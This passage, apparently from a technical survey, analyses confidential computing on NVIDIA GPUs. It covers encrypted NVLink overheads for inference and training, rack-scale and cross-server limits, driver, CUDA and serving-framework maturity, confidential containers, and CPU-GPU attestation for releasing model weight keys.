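| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Reads by the GPU's compute units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

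The paper gives the loss for both collective operations as 10%, but the speeds it reports work out to losses of 16% and 13%. With these corrected figures, collective operations lose about as much as simple transfers, which undermines the paper's explanation that they lose less because they hide some of the delay.

The delay for small writes has increased far more than the bandwidth has fallen. This added delay is likely to hurt expert parallelism most, since a GPU may send only a few tokens to each expert.

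**Switch multicast.** An NVSwitch can normally copy one GPU's message to several others, so the GPU sends it only once. Confidential mode blocks this feature, so programs that use it need a different method. Encryption may not be the only reason, because Protected PCIe doesn't support multicast either, even though its NVLink traffic is in plaintext. Asad and Grunseid had to change one optimised all-reduce in SGLang to work without multicast.

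The choice of baseline therefore matters. NVIDIA found that protection reduced the B300's throughput by 1.0–7.5%, but the unprotected system in its test ran without symmetric memory, an SGLang option intended to speed up exchanges between GPUs. A customer who normally uses that option could lose more throughput than NVIDIA measured if the option is unavailable or less effective in confidential mode.

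### Serving a model on four or eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid tested protected inference on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that has 229 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token. They ran the model with tensor parallelism in the patched version of SGLang. Their main test used 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. They repeated the test five times in each mode and took the median.

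Protection reduced throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs. On eight GPUs, it reduced throughput by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. The eight-GPU loss was within measurement noise for one to eight simultaneous requests, then rose with load and levelled off at 5.4% for 64 and 128.

Asad and Grunseid say the loss was smaller on four GPUs because fewer GPUs take part in each all-reduce, which leaves less traffic to encrypt. That explanation is plausible for the main test, but the difference disappeared with 256-token answers, where the loss was about 15% on four GPUs and 14% on eight.

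A better reason to use four GPUs for this model is that adding four more barely increased protected throughput, from about 2,420 tokens per second to 2,500. Two copies of the model on four GPUs each could serve 64 requests at about 4,840 tokens per second if they did not slow each other down, whereas a single copy on eight GPUs reached 3,943 with the same number of requests.

The length of the answer had the largest effect. The last column of this table is calculated from the throughput figures and shows how much server time protection adds to each request:

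| Answer length, tokens | Unprotected, tokens per second | Protected, tokens per second | Throughput lost | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 2,048, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 9 ms |
| 2,048, medians of five runs | 2,582–2,586 | 2,493–2,510 | 2.8–3.6% | 23–30 ms |

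The 1.1% comes from a single run, and single runs vary by about two percentage points. The repeated test with the same settings is more reliable, so the loss falls from about 14% to about 3%.

Encrypted traffic can explain this decline. Each all-reduce carries results for every token of the prompt during prefill, but for only one token per request during decode. A request with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer sends results for 1,280 tokens through each layer, or 5 for every token it produces. With a 2,048-token answer, the ratio falls to 1.5. Asad and Grunseid add that the small exchanges during decode mostly take place while the GPU is waiting for its own memory, so encrypting them adds little time. The nearly constant 25–30 milliseconds per request is consistent with this explanation, because every request in the table had a prompt of the same length.

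A second experiment varied the prompt length, with 256-token answers and some of SGLang's optimisations switched off. MiniMax-M2.7 used tensor parallelism across two GPUs for its attention layers. Qwen3.5-397B used none, so each GPU handled attention for its own share of the requests.

| Prompt length, tokens | With tensor parallelism: throughput lost | Extra time per request | Without it: throughput lost | Extra time per request |
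|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 23 ms | 11.1% | 37 ms |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 41 ms | 8.3% | 34 ms |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 47 ms | 2.2% | 15 ms |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 96 ms | 1.9% | 25 ms |

With tensor parallelism, the extra time roughly quadrupled as the prompt grew eightfold. Without tensor parallelism, the extra time did not grow, so it became a smaller share of the total as the GPUs did more arithmetic. This is good evidence that tensor-parallel traffic affects the extra time, but the two setups also used different models and different numbers of GPUs, four in one and eight in the other.

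One result contradicts the explanation that the extra 25 milliseconds in the earlier test came from encrypting the prompt's traffic. With 32,768-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and the normal settings, MiniMax-M2.7 lost no measurable throughput on eight GPUs. If the explanation were right, a prompt 32 times as long should have added about 0.8 seconds to a request that took 1.8 seconds of server time, which is too large a difference for random variation to hide. Some of the 25 milliseconds is probably a fixed delay in starting each request. The extra time needed to submit work to the GPU may contribute, since Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per submission with eight GPUs in confidential mode. Short answers clearly have the most overhead, but the reason is less certain than the paper suggests.

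### Training on eight GPUs

Training exchanges more data than inference, and protection slows it down more. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of their own on eight B200s:

| Model and division of work | Number format | Unprotected step | Protected step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, tensor parallelism | 16-bit (bf16) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, tensor parallelism | 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
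| About 43 billion parameters, expert parallelism | Not specified | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper's headline range of 10–13% leaves out the FP8 result. It attributes the entire slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, because matrix arithmetic and memory access run at normal speed. The all-reduce speeds allow a rough check. An encrypted all-reduce takes 185/156, or 1.19 times as long, so

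extra time ≈ share of the step spent waiting for exchanges × 0.19

For the main inference test, a 3% loss means that the GPUs spent about a sixth of their time waiting for exchanges, which is believable. For 16-bit training, a 13% increase would require them to spend about 70% of their time waiting, which seems high. The 24% increase for FP8 would require more than 100%, which is impossible. Even the larger bandwidth loss for transfers by the compute units would explain an increase of at most 22%.

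Something besides lower bandwidth must therefore slow down FP8 training. The cause may be the "delayed" method of choosing the number range for FP8, which can require many small exchanges between GPUs, the kind that the fourfold delay slows most. This is more likely than Asad and Grunseid's suggestion that FP8 shortens the arithmetic, so that exchanges take up a larger share of each step, because the FP8 step took 4% longer than the 16-bit step even without protection. Until someone measures this directly, 16-bit training is the safer choice on protected GPUs, at least with this software.

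Even so, an 11–24% slowdown is much smaller than the threefold slowdown that Lee and colleagues found after tuning. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the ratio between their results does not measure the improvement from Hopper to Blackwell. But hardware encryption on the link has made protected training on one server practical.

### From a server to a rack

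NVIDIA's NVL72 systems connect 72 GPUs through NVLink in a single rack. One generation combines Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs, and the other combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs. Protection has been announced for both, but this does not mean a customer can run one protected job across all 72 GPUs.

There is little evidence on Grace Blackwell. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report of 21 October, NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, and Google Cloud is extending its support to A4X Max machines, which use this type of rack. The report says confidential computing can be deployed in virtual machines, in containers or on bare metal, but does not specify which of these options work on Grace Blackwell or whether the protection covers the links between all 72 GPUs.

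The main news that day was Confidential Bare Metal, which gives the customer whole machines without a CVM. This may be the mode that Grace Blackwell supports. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative says the Vera CPU's confidential computing features made the first rack-scale TEE possible. If Vera Rubin is the first, Grace Blackwell's protection is presumably narrower.

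NVIDIA makes a much stronger promise for the newer system, saying that confidential computing extends across the full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. VentureBeat reported from the January 2026 announcement that the system encrypts every bus. The rack is now in full production, and Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported in October that customers could rent it from CoreWeave, a cloud company. These reports show that the hardware is available, but not that customers can already switch on protection for the whole rack.

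| System | Protection | Hardware | Speed with protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and B300, 8 GPUs | Supported, with encrypted NVLink | Available | Measured |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Announced, extent unclear | Available | No known measurement |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced for the whole rack | Available | No known measurement |

The results for eight B200s are a poor guide to the speed of a protected rack. Vera Rubin has twice the NVLink bandwidth per GPU, 3.6 terabytes per second instead of 1.8, and its encryption circuits would have to match that rate. Fixed delays could also matter more, because a ring all-reduce takes 142 steps across 72 GPUs and only 14 across eight. Developers can avoid such long rings by keeping tensor parallelism within small groups and dividing the experts among the rest of the rack, but expert parallelism relies on small messages, which are also sensitive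 to delay.

### Why networks between servers are the weakest link

Large training runs need more GPUs than one rack contains, and large inference services also run on many servers. Their GPUs normally communicate through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. The network card is outside the protected boundary, so giving it direct access would expose unencrypted data in GPU memory.

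The data has to take a detour through both servers' CPUs:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The first CVM decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and passes it to the network card.
3. The second CVM decrypts what it receives, encrypts it for its own GPU and places it in another bounce buffer.
4. The second GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

This replaces a direct transfer with three rounds of encryption and decryption, and the CPUs do most of that work. Chrapek and colleagues cite speeds of 3 GB/s for H100s in separate CVMs, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. They also say that network encryption such as IPsec can add up to 90% overhead. Asad and Grunseid confirm that the B200 has the same restriction, but they did not measure transfers between servers. No public measurement of such transfers on Blackwell is known.

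This could slow training severely. Suppose two servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model from the tests above and combine their gradients at every step. With 2 bytes per gradient, each server sends about 82 GB. This takes 2 seconds at 40 GB/s but 27 seconds at 3 GB/s, which is longer than the 15.8-second training step. The estimate is rough because a server with eight GPUs might use several connections at once, and some of the exchange could overlap with computation. But it shows why the 11–24% measured on one server does not apply to a cluster.

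**Separating prefill from decode.** Many large services run prefill and decode on different servers, because prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory bandwidth. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this the standard approach for large-scale serving. After prefill, the first server has to send the request's key-value cache to the second. The paper expresses the required bandwidth as

Φ(*l*) = S(*l*) / T(*l*)

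where S is the size of the cache for a prompt of *l* tokens and T is the time that prefill takes. If the network is slower than Φ, finished caches pile up and the prefill server has to wait.

A model the size of Llama 3 70B, for example, stores about 0.33 MB per token in its cache, or 2.7 GB for an 8,192-token prompt. If prefill takes one second, the server must send 2.7 GB/s for this stream of requests alone. A 40 GB/s connection can easily carry that, but it would take up nearly all of a 3 GB/s connection. Without protection, a server can hide much of the transfer time by sending the cache while it processes the next prompt. This overlap is harder in confidential mode because copies between the GPU and CPU tend to block other work. A customer who needs protection may therefore do better to run both phases on the same server, even if this uses the hardware less efficiently.

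With separate servers, operators can also use different chips for the two phases, such as NVIDIA's Rubin CPX for prefill. Both kinds of chip would then need a TEE, and the path between them would need to be protected.

Under TDISP, a CVM could accept both the GPU and the network card as trusted devices. Asad and Grunseid expect that the card could then exchange data directly with GPU memory over an encrypted PCIe link, without the detour, but the software and hardware they tested did not yet support any of this. The customer would also have to trust the card's hardware and firmware. TDISP protects only the PCIe link, so the card would still have to encrypt everything it sends over the network.

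Some researchers avoid the problem by protecting less. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that training large models inside one server's TEE is impractical, and that TEE support is inconsistent across the accelerators used in training. Its system, AFTUNE, lets the training run on ordinary hardware and records cryptographic evidence. A TEE later repeats selected parts of the calculation and checks whether the results match. This can reveal whether a company trained the model as it claimed, but it does not keep the data or weights secret from whoever operates the training hardware.

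### Clusters of other accelerators

No other accelerator has a publicly documented and tested equivalent of Blackwell's encrypted NVLink. Google has not said whether it encrypts the links between its TPUs. The Graphcore and Huawei prototypes and the FPGA designs discussed earlier protect only one chip at a time. A customer who wanted to link several FPGAs would have to build encryption into the circuits that connect them.

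AMD's Helios rack competes with NVIDIA's rack-scale systems. According to VentureBeat, AMD has focused on open standards for connecting accelerators, while NVIDIA chose to build confidential computing into every component. Open standards could eventually let accelerators from different companies share a protected link, but each device would need compatible encryption and a way to prove its identity to the others.

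## Drivers, serving frameworks and developer tools

Most customers who want a protected accelerator will use an NVIDIA GPU, so the software's maturity depends mainly on NVIDIA and the open-source projects around it. Protection affects nearly every layer of the server. In the table, the host is the physical server, the guest is the system inside the CVM, and QEMU is the program on the host that creates the CVM.

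| Layer | What it has to do differently | Source code | Main constraint in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Start the GPU in confidential mode | Closed | Must match the driver and the mode |
| Host kernel and QEMU | Start the CVM and pass the GPU to it | Open | Linux 6.17 or later for containers; QEMU needs extra patches |
| Guest kernel | Keep its memory private and share only bounce buffers | Open | Linux 6.11 or later |
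| GPU driver | Open an encrypted session with the GPU | Kernel part open, the rest closed | Version 580 or later |
| CUDA | Encrypt copies and reject some calls | Closed | Must not be newer than the driver allows |
| PyTorch | Nothing | Open | Shares CUDA's limits |
| Serving framework | Nothing in order to run, several things in order to run fast | Open for SGLang and vLLM | The changes were not yet standard in June 2026 |
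| Container system | Give each group of containers its own CVM | Mostly open | Only one container runtime, containerd |

### From the firmware to the driver

Each version of the GPU's firmware works only with certain drivers and modes, which NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists. NVIDIA does not support returning a Hopper server to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once it has version 1.8.0, presumably to keep attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws. Owners therefore cannot undo a faulty update by going back that far. One faulty version was 1.6.0, with which a GPU or NVSwitch could disappear from the PCIe link after a power cycle until someone rebooted the server.

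The server's firmware also needs the right settings. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* takes 21 pages to cover the prerequisites, configuration and checks for one manufacturer's servers with Hopper GPUs.

Host kernel support has improved most. In 2024, NVIDIA required modified versions of Linux, 5.19 for AMD processors and 6.2 for Intel. By August 2025, according to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, AMD servers could use a standard Linux 6.11, but Intel servers still needed a modified 6.12. For containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now recommends Ubuntu 25.10 with its default kernel. QEMU still needs patches, and NVIDIA's first general release for containers lists it as version 10.1 "+ Patches".

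Older versions of QEMU also have a bug that makes the host need twice as much memory as it can give to its virtual machines, so a server with 2 TB can allocate only 1 TB. Ubuntu 25.10 is the first Ubuntu release to include the fix, according to an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025).

The guide also recommends running the driver only in the guest, because a host that loads the driver takes control of the GPU and cannot pass it to the CVM. Administrators should keep the driver running even when no program is using the GPU. Otherwise the driver shuts down and discards its session keys, and the GPU will not negotiate new ones until a reset has wiped its memory. A service would then have to reload its weights.

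Asad and Grunseid traced the encryption of bulk copies to OpenSSL, an open-source cryptography library. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, which uses newer processor instructions to encrypt faster. Ubuntu 24.04, the guest system in the driver 580 release notes, comes with version 3.0, so a customer who follows those notes without upgrading OpenSSL gets slower transfers.

### What CUDA leaves out

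Programs can still allocate GPU memory, copy data and start GPU programs as usual. The calls that fail mostly do so for one of three reasons:

- **They would take data outside the protected boundary.** CUDA programs cannot share memory with graphics software or other external devices, and network cards cannot access GPU memory directly.
- **They need direct access to the CPU's memory.** A program cannot register memory it already has as pinned memory.
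- **NVIDIA has not implemented them for confidential mode.** One example is the Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes run on a GPU at the same time. The driver 580 notes say that a future release might support it.

Some copies to and from CUDA arrays, a format for images and other grids, also fail because the data might have to change layout during the encrypted copy. Customers cannot use Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that divides a GPU into isolated partitions, so a small model occupies a whole protected GPU even if it would fit on a fraction of one.

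Comparing the driver 580 notes with those that NVIDIA (2024) published for the first general release shows how fast this is changing:

| | February 2024, driver 550 | August 2025, driver 580 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | H100 | Hopper, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 |
| GPUs in one CVM | 1 | 1, or 8 on Hopper with unencrypted NVLink |
| Renewing encryption keys | Only by restarting the CVM | Possible without a restart, apparently only with a single Hopper GPU |
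| Direct access to pinned CPU memory | No | No |
| NVIDIA's sample programs expected to fail | 12 | 11, plus 2 more in Protected PCIe mode |

NVIDIA added hardware quickly, but the limits on programs hardly changed. Ten of the 12 sample programs that failed in 2024 were still listed as failing 18 months later. NVIDIA's 2026 container releases continue this pattern.

The 2024 notes also gave a system-wide limit of 18 CUDA contexts at a time. The 2025 guide gives no number, but says the maximum depends on how many secure copy channels the GPU has. Customers who open several contexts to load weights faster therefore use up a limited resource.

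### Wrong timings, blocked profilers and no pinned memory

Three of these restrictions can make a program slow without causing an error.

**Event timing.** Many GPU libraries contain several versions of the same operation and choose between them by autotuning, which means timing each version and keeping the fastest. They usually time them with CUDA events, which are markers that the GPU timestamps when it reaches them. Asad and Grunseid found that in confidential mode the measured time between two events can be negative. Suppose version A takes 40 microseconds and version B takes 55, but the measurements are 52 and −3. The autotuner picks B, and the program runs more slowly from then on without any warning.

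Developers can work around this by reading the GPU's own clock from inside the GPU program, or by measuring the throughput of the whole job. Asad and Grunseid say NVIDIA disabled event timing deliberately to prevent timing side channels. That explanation is doubtful, because a program can still read the GPU's clock and get much the same information. NVIDIA's driver 580 notes also list event timing among the functions a future release might support, which suggests that the feature is unfinished. The guide published two months later simply calls the results inaccurate and advises against using them.

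**Profiling.** A profiler records when each GPU operation starts and ends, so developers can see which ones are slow. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, starts in confidential mode but turns off GPU tracing to avoid leaking protected data. Developers can still profile the CPU, trace system calls and measure total throughput.

NVIDIA's developer mode turns more of the tools back on, but the GPU then fails attestation, so a key server should not send it real weights or data. Developers can profile a program with test data in developer mode or on an unprotected GPU, but neither fully reproduces production conditions. Asad and Grunseid traced runs in a debugging mode and tested speed in separate runs, because tracing slows the GPU down. Better tools might have settled their disagreement with Yin and Wang over whether commands or copies cause most of the delay.

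Monitoring GPU utilisation can miss a slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a protected GPU working more slowly while it still reported 100% utilisation. In one of their early tests, a job showed a 16% performance loss, which fell to 2% after a reboot.

**Pinned memory.** Pinning a CVM's private memory does not speed up transfers, because the GPU cannot read that memory. Registering existing memory as pinned fails with an error. Allocating new pinned memory seems to succeed, but in Protected PCIe mode CUDA reports the memory as managed, meaning that it belongs to CUDA's unified memory. This keeps existing programs working, and it may also be why Verma and Drean found pinned memory slower than ordinary memory. NVIDIA's library for image and signal processing relies on pinned memory internally and might not work at all.

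### Direct device access in Linux

Direct access through TDISP would remove the reason for the restrictions on pinned memory. The initial support in Linux 6.19 covers only the early steps, which are link encryption and device authentication. It is unclear how much of the rest later kernels include.

A newer kernel alone is not enough, because the CPU's security software, the guest kernel, the GPU driver and the GPU's firmware must all support the same steps. Asad and Grunseid used Linux 7.0.9 and driver 595, both newer than anything in NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, but their system still lacked direct access. Customers who buy a protected server now should plan for bounce buffers and treat TDISP as a possible later improvement.

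### PyTorch, SGLang and vLLM

PyTorch reaches the GPU through CUDA and runs without changes, but it has the same gaps as CUDA. Its option for loading training data into pinned memory brings no benefit, and its timing functions use CUDA events.

Version matching causes more trouble. PyTorch packages and container images usually include their own CUDA libraries, which can normally be somewhat newer than the driver. Confidential mode supports neither of the two mechanisms that allow this, so a customer who wants a new PyTorch build may have to update the driver first, then check that the firmware supports the new driver.

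Serving frameworks run unmodified too, but protection can cost them a third or more of their throughput. Asad and Grunseid tested four changes that recover most of it:

- A separate worker thread waits for new tokens to reach the CPU.
- The framework stops asking for pinned memory.
- The autotuner uses the GPU's clock instead of CUDA events.
- With several GPUs, an optimised all-reduce runs without the switch multicast that confidential mode blocks.

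In June 2026, the worker thread was not yet standard in released versions of the frameworks Asad and Grunseid tested. Their changes to SGLang were in a separate branch called cc-fixes, and developers were working on similar patches for the main projects. Those developers report losses of 40–87% under heavy load without the worker thread. Asad and Grunseid call the changes NVIDIA's patches in some places and their own work in others, so it is unclear who will maintain them. It is also unclear whether SGLang or vLLM has adopted them since June.

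vLLM users have a partial remedy that requires no patch, which is to switch off the overlap between steps. Yin and Wang found that the overlap saves about 3 milliseconds per step on an unprotected GPU but adds about 4 milliseconds in confidential mode. A customer has to know about this setting, because vLLM does not choose it automatically for a protected GPU.

### Confidential containers

Companies usually package a service as a container, which holds a program and its libraries, and use Kubernetes to distribute containers across servers. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so anyone who controls the host can read their memory. The open-source project Confidential Containers puts each pod, a group of containers that run together, into its own small CVM.

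In March 2026, NVIDIA presented a reference architecture that combines this project with its GPUs. Starting a protected pod takes roughly these steps, according to the documentation of NVIDIA:

1. NVIDIA's GPU Operator switches the server's GPUs to confidential mode and reserves them for virtual machines.
2. Kubernetes assigns the pod to the server. Kata Containers, an open-source program, starts a CVM for the pod and attaches the GPU.
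3. An agent inside the CVM prepares to run the containers. It rejects any command from the host that the customer's policy does not allow.
4. An open-source key service called Trustee checks evidence from the CPU and the GPU, and then releases the customer's keys.
5. The CVM downloads the container image itself, checks its signature and decrypts it in private memory.

Step 3 is necessary because a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside any running container. On an ordinary server, the host would download the image in step 5 and have access to its contents. Red Hat (2026) describes a further safeguard for settings such as certificates and server addresses. The customer supplies them when creating the pod, and the CVM includes them in its attestation, so the host cannot replace them unnoticed.

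The GPU version of confidential containers has developed quickly. The early-access release described in NVIDIA's *Platform Support* worked only with Hopper GPUs and AMD processors, allowed one GPU per container and could not upgrade an existing cluster. The first general release added support for Intel processors, Blackwell GPUs and multi-GPU operation. Red Hat considers confidential containers ready for production on OpenShift, a widely used commercial version of Kubernetes, but offers their use with NVIDIA GPUs only as a technology preview.

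NVIDIA lists limitations that affect how operators can build a cluster. Every GPU on a server must be in confidential mode, so protected and ordinary GPU jobs cannot share a server. The software must also run directly on the physical host because it does not support one virtual machine inside another, so a customer cannot install it on a rented ordinary virtual machine.

By default, environment variables and configuration files come from Kubernetes, so an attacker who controls Kubernetes can change them. The host could also attach malicious storage or withhold data a service needs. The CVM does not protect against flaws in the application.

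NVIDIA also considers most physical attacks out of scope and says the servers should be in physically secure data centres. But one of the architecture's main purposes is to let a model company install its weights in a customer's own data centre without exposing them to the customer's administrators. The customer controls that building, so the company cannot rely on the building's security to protect the weights from the customer. Encryption on the links still makes physical attacks harder.

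### Three ways to deploy

Sina reported that NVIDIA has offered Confidential Bare Metal, as well as confidential virtual machines and containers, since 21 October 2026. The three modes differ mainly in how much software the customer has to trust. In all three, the customer must also trust the CPU, the GPU and their firmware.

| Mode | Kept out of the TCB | Software inside the TCB | What the protection depends on |
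|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | The host's software and administrators | The complete guest system that the customer installs | The customer must close off remote access to the guest |
| Confidential container | The host's software and, mostly, Kubernetes | A small standard guest, its agent and the container | The policy must block unwanted commands |
| Confidential Bare Metal | The owner of the infrastructure | The complete host system, along with the customer's administrators | The customer must secure the whole machine |

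A virtual machine lets the customer choose the operating system and keep it running for a long time, but anything installed in it becomes part of the TCB. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* therefore specifies a minimal version of Ubuntu with no remote login and no administrator command line. NVIDIA updated this reference architecture for self-hosted virtual machines in June 2026. Its *Limitations and Open Questions* page lists no problems specific to virtual machines and only links to the list for containers.

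A container usually needs less software in the guest, but it adds an agent and a policy that the customer must write correctly. NVIDIA provides a tool that generates the policy, but the customer still has to check that the policy doesn't allow more than the service needs.

The new mode, Confidential Bare Metal, has no CVM. Its name is easy to confuse with the confidential containers "on bare metal" that Red Hat and others describe, where the container system runs directly on the physical server but each pod still has its own CVM. NVIDIA aims Confidential Bare Metal at AI labs and model providers with dedicated hosts.

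According to Sina, the AI company Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes bare metal as the option that isolates customers best but costs the most, and says virtual machines should meet most needs at a lower cost. That advice concerns ordinary servers, but the cost of renting and cleaning whole machines applies equally to protected ones.

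### How mature is the software?

Most code runs without changes on a protected GPU. Schambach and colleagues ran a standard January 2025 container image of NVIDIA's Triton inference server inside a CVM to serve Llama 3.1 8B on such a GPU. In the FAQ on its product page, NVIDIA says that many supported workloads need no changes to the application, which is correct for ordinary inference and training. Programs that depend on graphics, partitioned GPUs or direct network access need changes or won't work at all. NVIDIA's promise elsewhere on the page that companies can protect any model without code changes and with "a few keystrokes" is therefore too broad, and Hailu's guide shows that preparing a server takes more work than that.

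Without tuning, the software loses speed in confidential mode, and the loss is more noticeable on newer GPUs. Yin and Wang found that the same version of vLLM lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. NVIDIA reached 98% of normal speed in its best tests, but a customer needs the patches, the right settings and a recent OpenSSL to come close. The frameworks' performance can fairly be called immature until they detect confidential mode and adjust to it automatically.

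Debugging is the least mature area, and it may stay that way. NVIDIA could fix event timing and better summarize the time spent on encryption. But some restrictions are likely to remain, because a profiler that shows exactly what a protected program is doing can also reveal secrets. Developers will need to build their own timing and logging into their programs before deployment.

Outsiders can inspect a growing part of the system, but not the most important parts. The host kernel, QEMU, Kata Containers, Trustee and the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver are open source, and NVIDIA publishes tools and libraries in its *nvTrust* repository. The GPU's firmware and most of CUDA remain closed. A customer can verify that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but cannot read it or rebuild it from source.

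Gu and colleagues could not confirm how CUDA's own transfers protect data, because the software is closed. Asad and Grunseid later copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a CVM and recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk copies from the GPU, but smaller pieces of data could still leave the GPU unencrypted by another route.

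## Attestation and its use in verifying AI development

Customers cannot read the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, but they can use attestation to check which versions a server is running. For a CVM with a GPU, they have to check signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU and establish that the two reports describe the same system.

### From the challenge to the key

Suppose a model company has sent encrypted weights to a customer's data centre. It will release the decryption key only to its own serving program, running in an Intel TDX CVM with an NVIDIA GPU. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, an attestation verifier checks the evidence and a separate key broker releases the key. The exchange could go as follows:

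1. The verifier sends the CVM a fresh random number.
2. A program in the CVM asks the GPU for a report. The GPU signs it with an attestation key, which it derived at start-up from a secret fused into the chip and the hashes of its firmware.
3. The verifier checks that the certificates for this key lead back to NVIDIA.
4. The verifier compares the hashes in the GPU's report with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.
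5. The CVM creates a one-time key pair. It ties the public key, the random number and the GPU's report to the CPU's report, which the CPU's attestation software then signs.
6. The verifier checks the CPU's report and compares its measurements with those of the serving program that the model company has approved.
7. The key broker encrypts the key for the weights with the CVM's public key. Only this CVM can decrypt it and load the model.

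Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part of this process on an H100. The GPU supplies two certificates and NVIDIA's driver supplies three. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has compromised the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. If a hash does not match a permitted value, the GPU fails the check.

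Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but Gu and colleagues observed a start-up sequence in which the keys already exist by that point. A remote party therefore cannot rely on the GPU to enforce attestation.

Step 5 binds the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes a service that rents out GPU servers belonging to anonymous owners. Its CVMs embed the GPU's report in the CPU report's user-data field, presumably as a hash, since the field holds only 64 bytes. The signature on the CPU's report then covers both, so the owner cannot swap in another GPU's report afterwards.

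Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, combines the evidence differently. According to Intel (2026), it checks the CPU's report itself, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and puts both results into one signed token. Intel's design allows the GPU to be on a remote server, so the token alone doesn't prove that the two chips are connected. For proof of the connection, the customer has to rely on the measured software in the CVM. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, likewise treats the CPU as the anchor of trust for the GPU.

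Patidar and colleagues release the key to the CVM's disk early in the boot process, after checking only the CPU's report, and check the GPU later. A model company using such a system should encrypt the weights with a separate key and release that key only after both checks.

### What a valid result proves

| Statement | Does attestation prove it? |
|---|---|
| The CPU and GPU are genuine | Yes, unless someone has stolen a signing key |
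| The GPU runs approved firmware with debugging disabled | Yes |
| The CVM started with the expected software | Yes |
| That software is honest | No, someone has to inspect it |
| Nothing else has started in the CVM since | Only if the measured software prevents or records it |
| The server is in a particular building | No |
| The owner has no other servers doing related work | No |

A launch measurement doesn't cover software that starts later, a gap that is easy to overlook. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a CVM that contains a whole Kubernetes node. Two groups of containers on this node run different programs but have the same launch measurement, so either could obtain the other's secrets. The company's solution gives each program its own identity and binds that identity to the attestation.

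A valid report can also come from the wrong machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that the evidence must be bound to the endpoint that receives the client's data. Otherwise, a host could show the client a report from a genuine CVM and direct the data elsewhere. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses location by linking the CVM's report to evidence from a security chip in the cloud provider's server, which shows that both come from the same physical machine.

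The verifier must also decide whether the attested configuration is safe enough. The rental service that Patidar and colleagues describe starts its GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, which leaves traffic between Hopper GPUs in plaintext, so the servers' anonymous owners might tap it. Attestation would still succeed, because the GPUs are in the required mode.

### Eight GPUs and their switches

With eight Hopper GPUs in one CVM, the verifier has to check each GPU and each of the four switches between them. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the verification tool first counts the devices and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing. It then attests the GPUs and, if they pass, the switches. Finally, it checks how the devices are connected (the topology) before marking the GPUs as ready. This last check is needed because all twelve devices could be genuine and return valid reports,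 yet still be wired to something outside the protected system.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run with eight GPUs and four switches. Customers cannot configure the tool's built-in policies, so any customer with stricter requirements has to apply them separately.

Intel's service accepts up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs in one request. It returns a token with one overall result and an entry for each GPU. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so a key broker that expects eight should also count the entries. Google Cloud has separate report formats for a single GPU, Protected PCIe and multi-GPU passthrough, which helps a verifier distinguish eight GPUs with plaintext links from eight with encrypted links.

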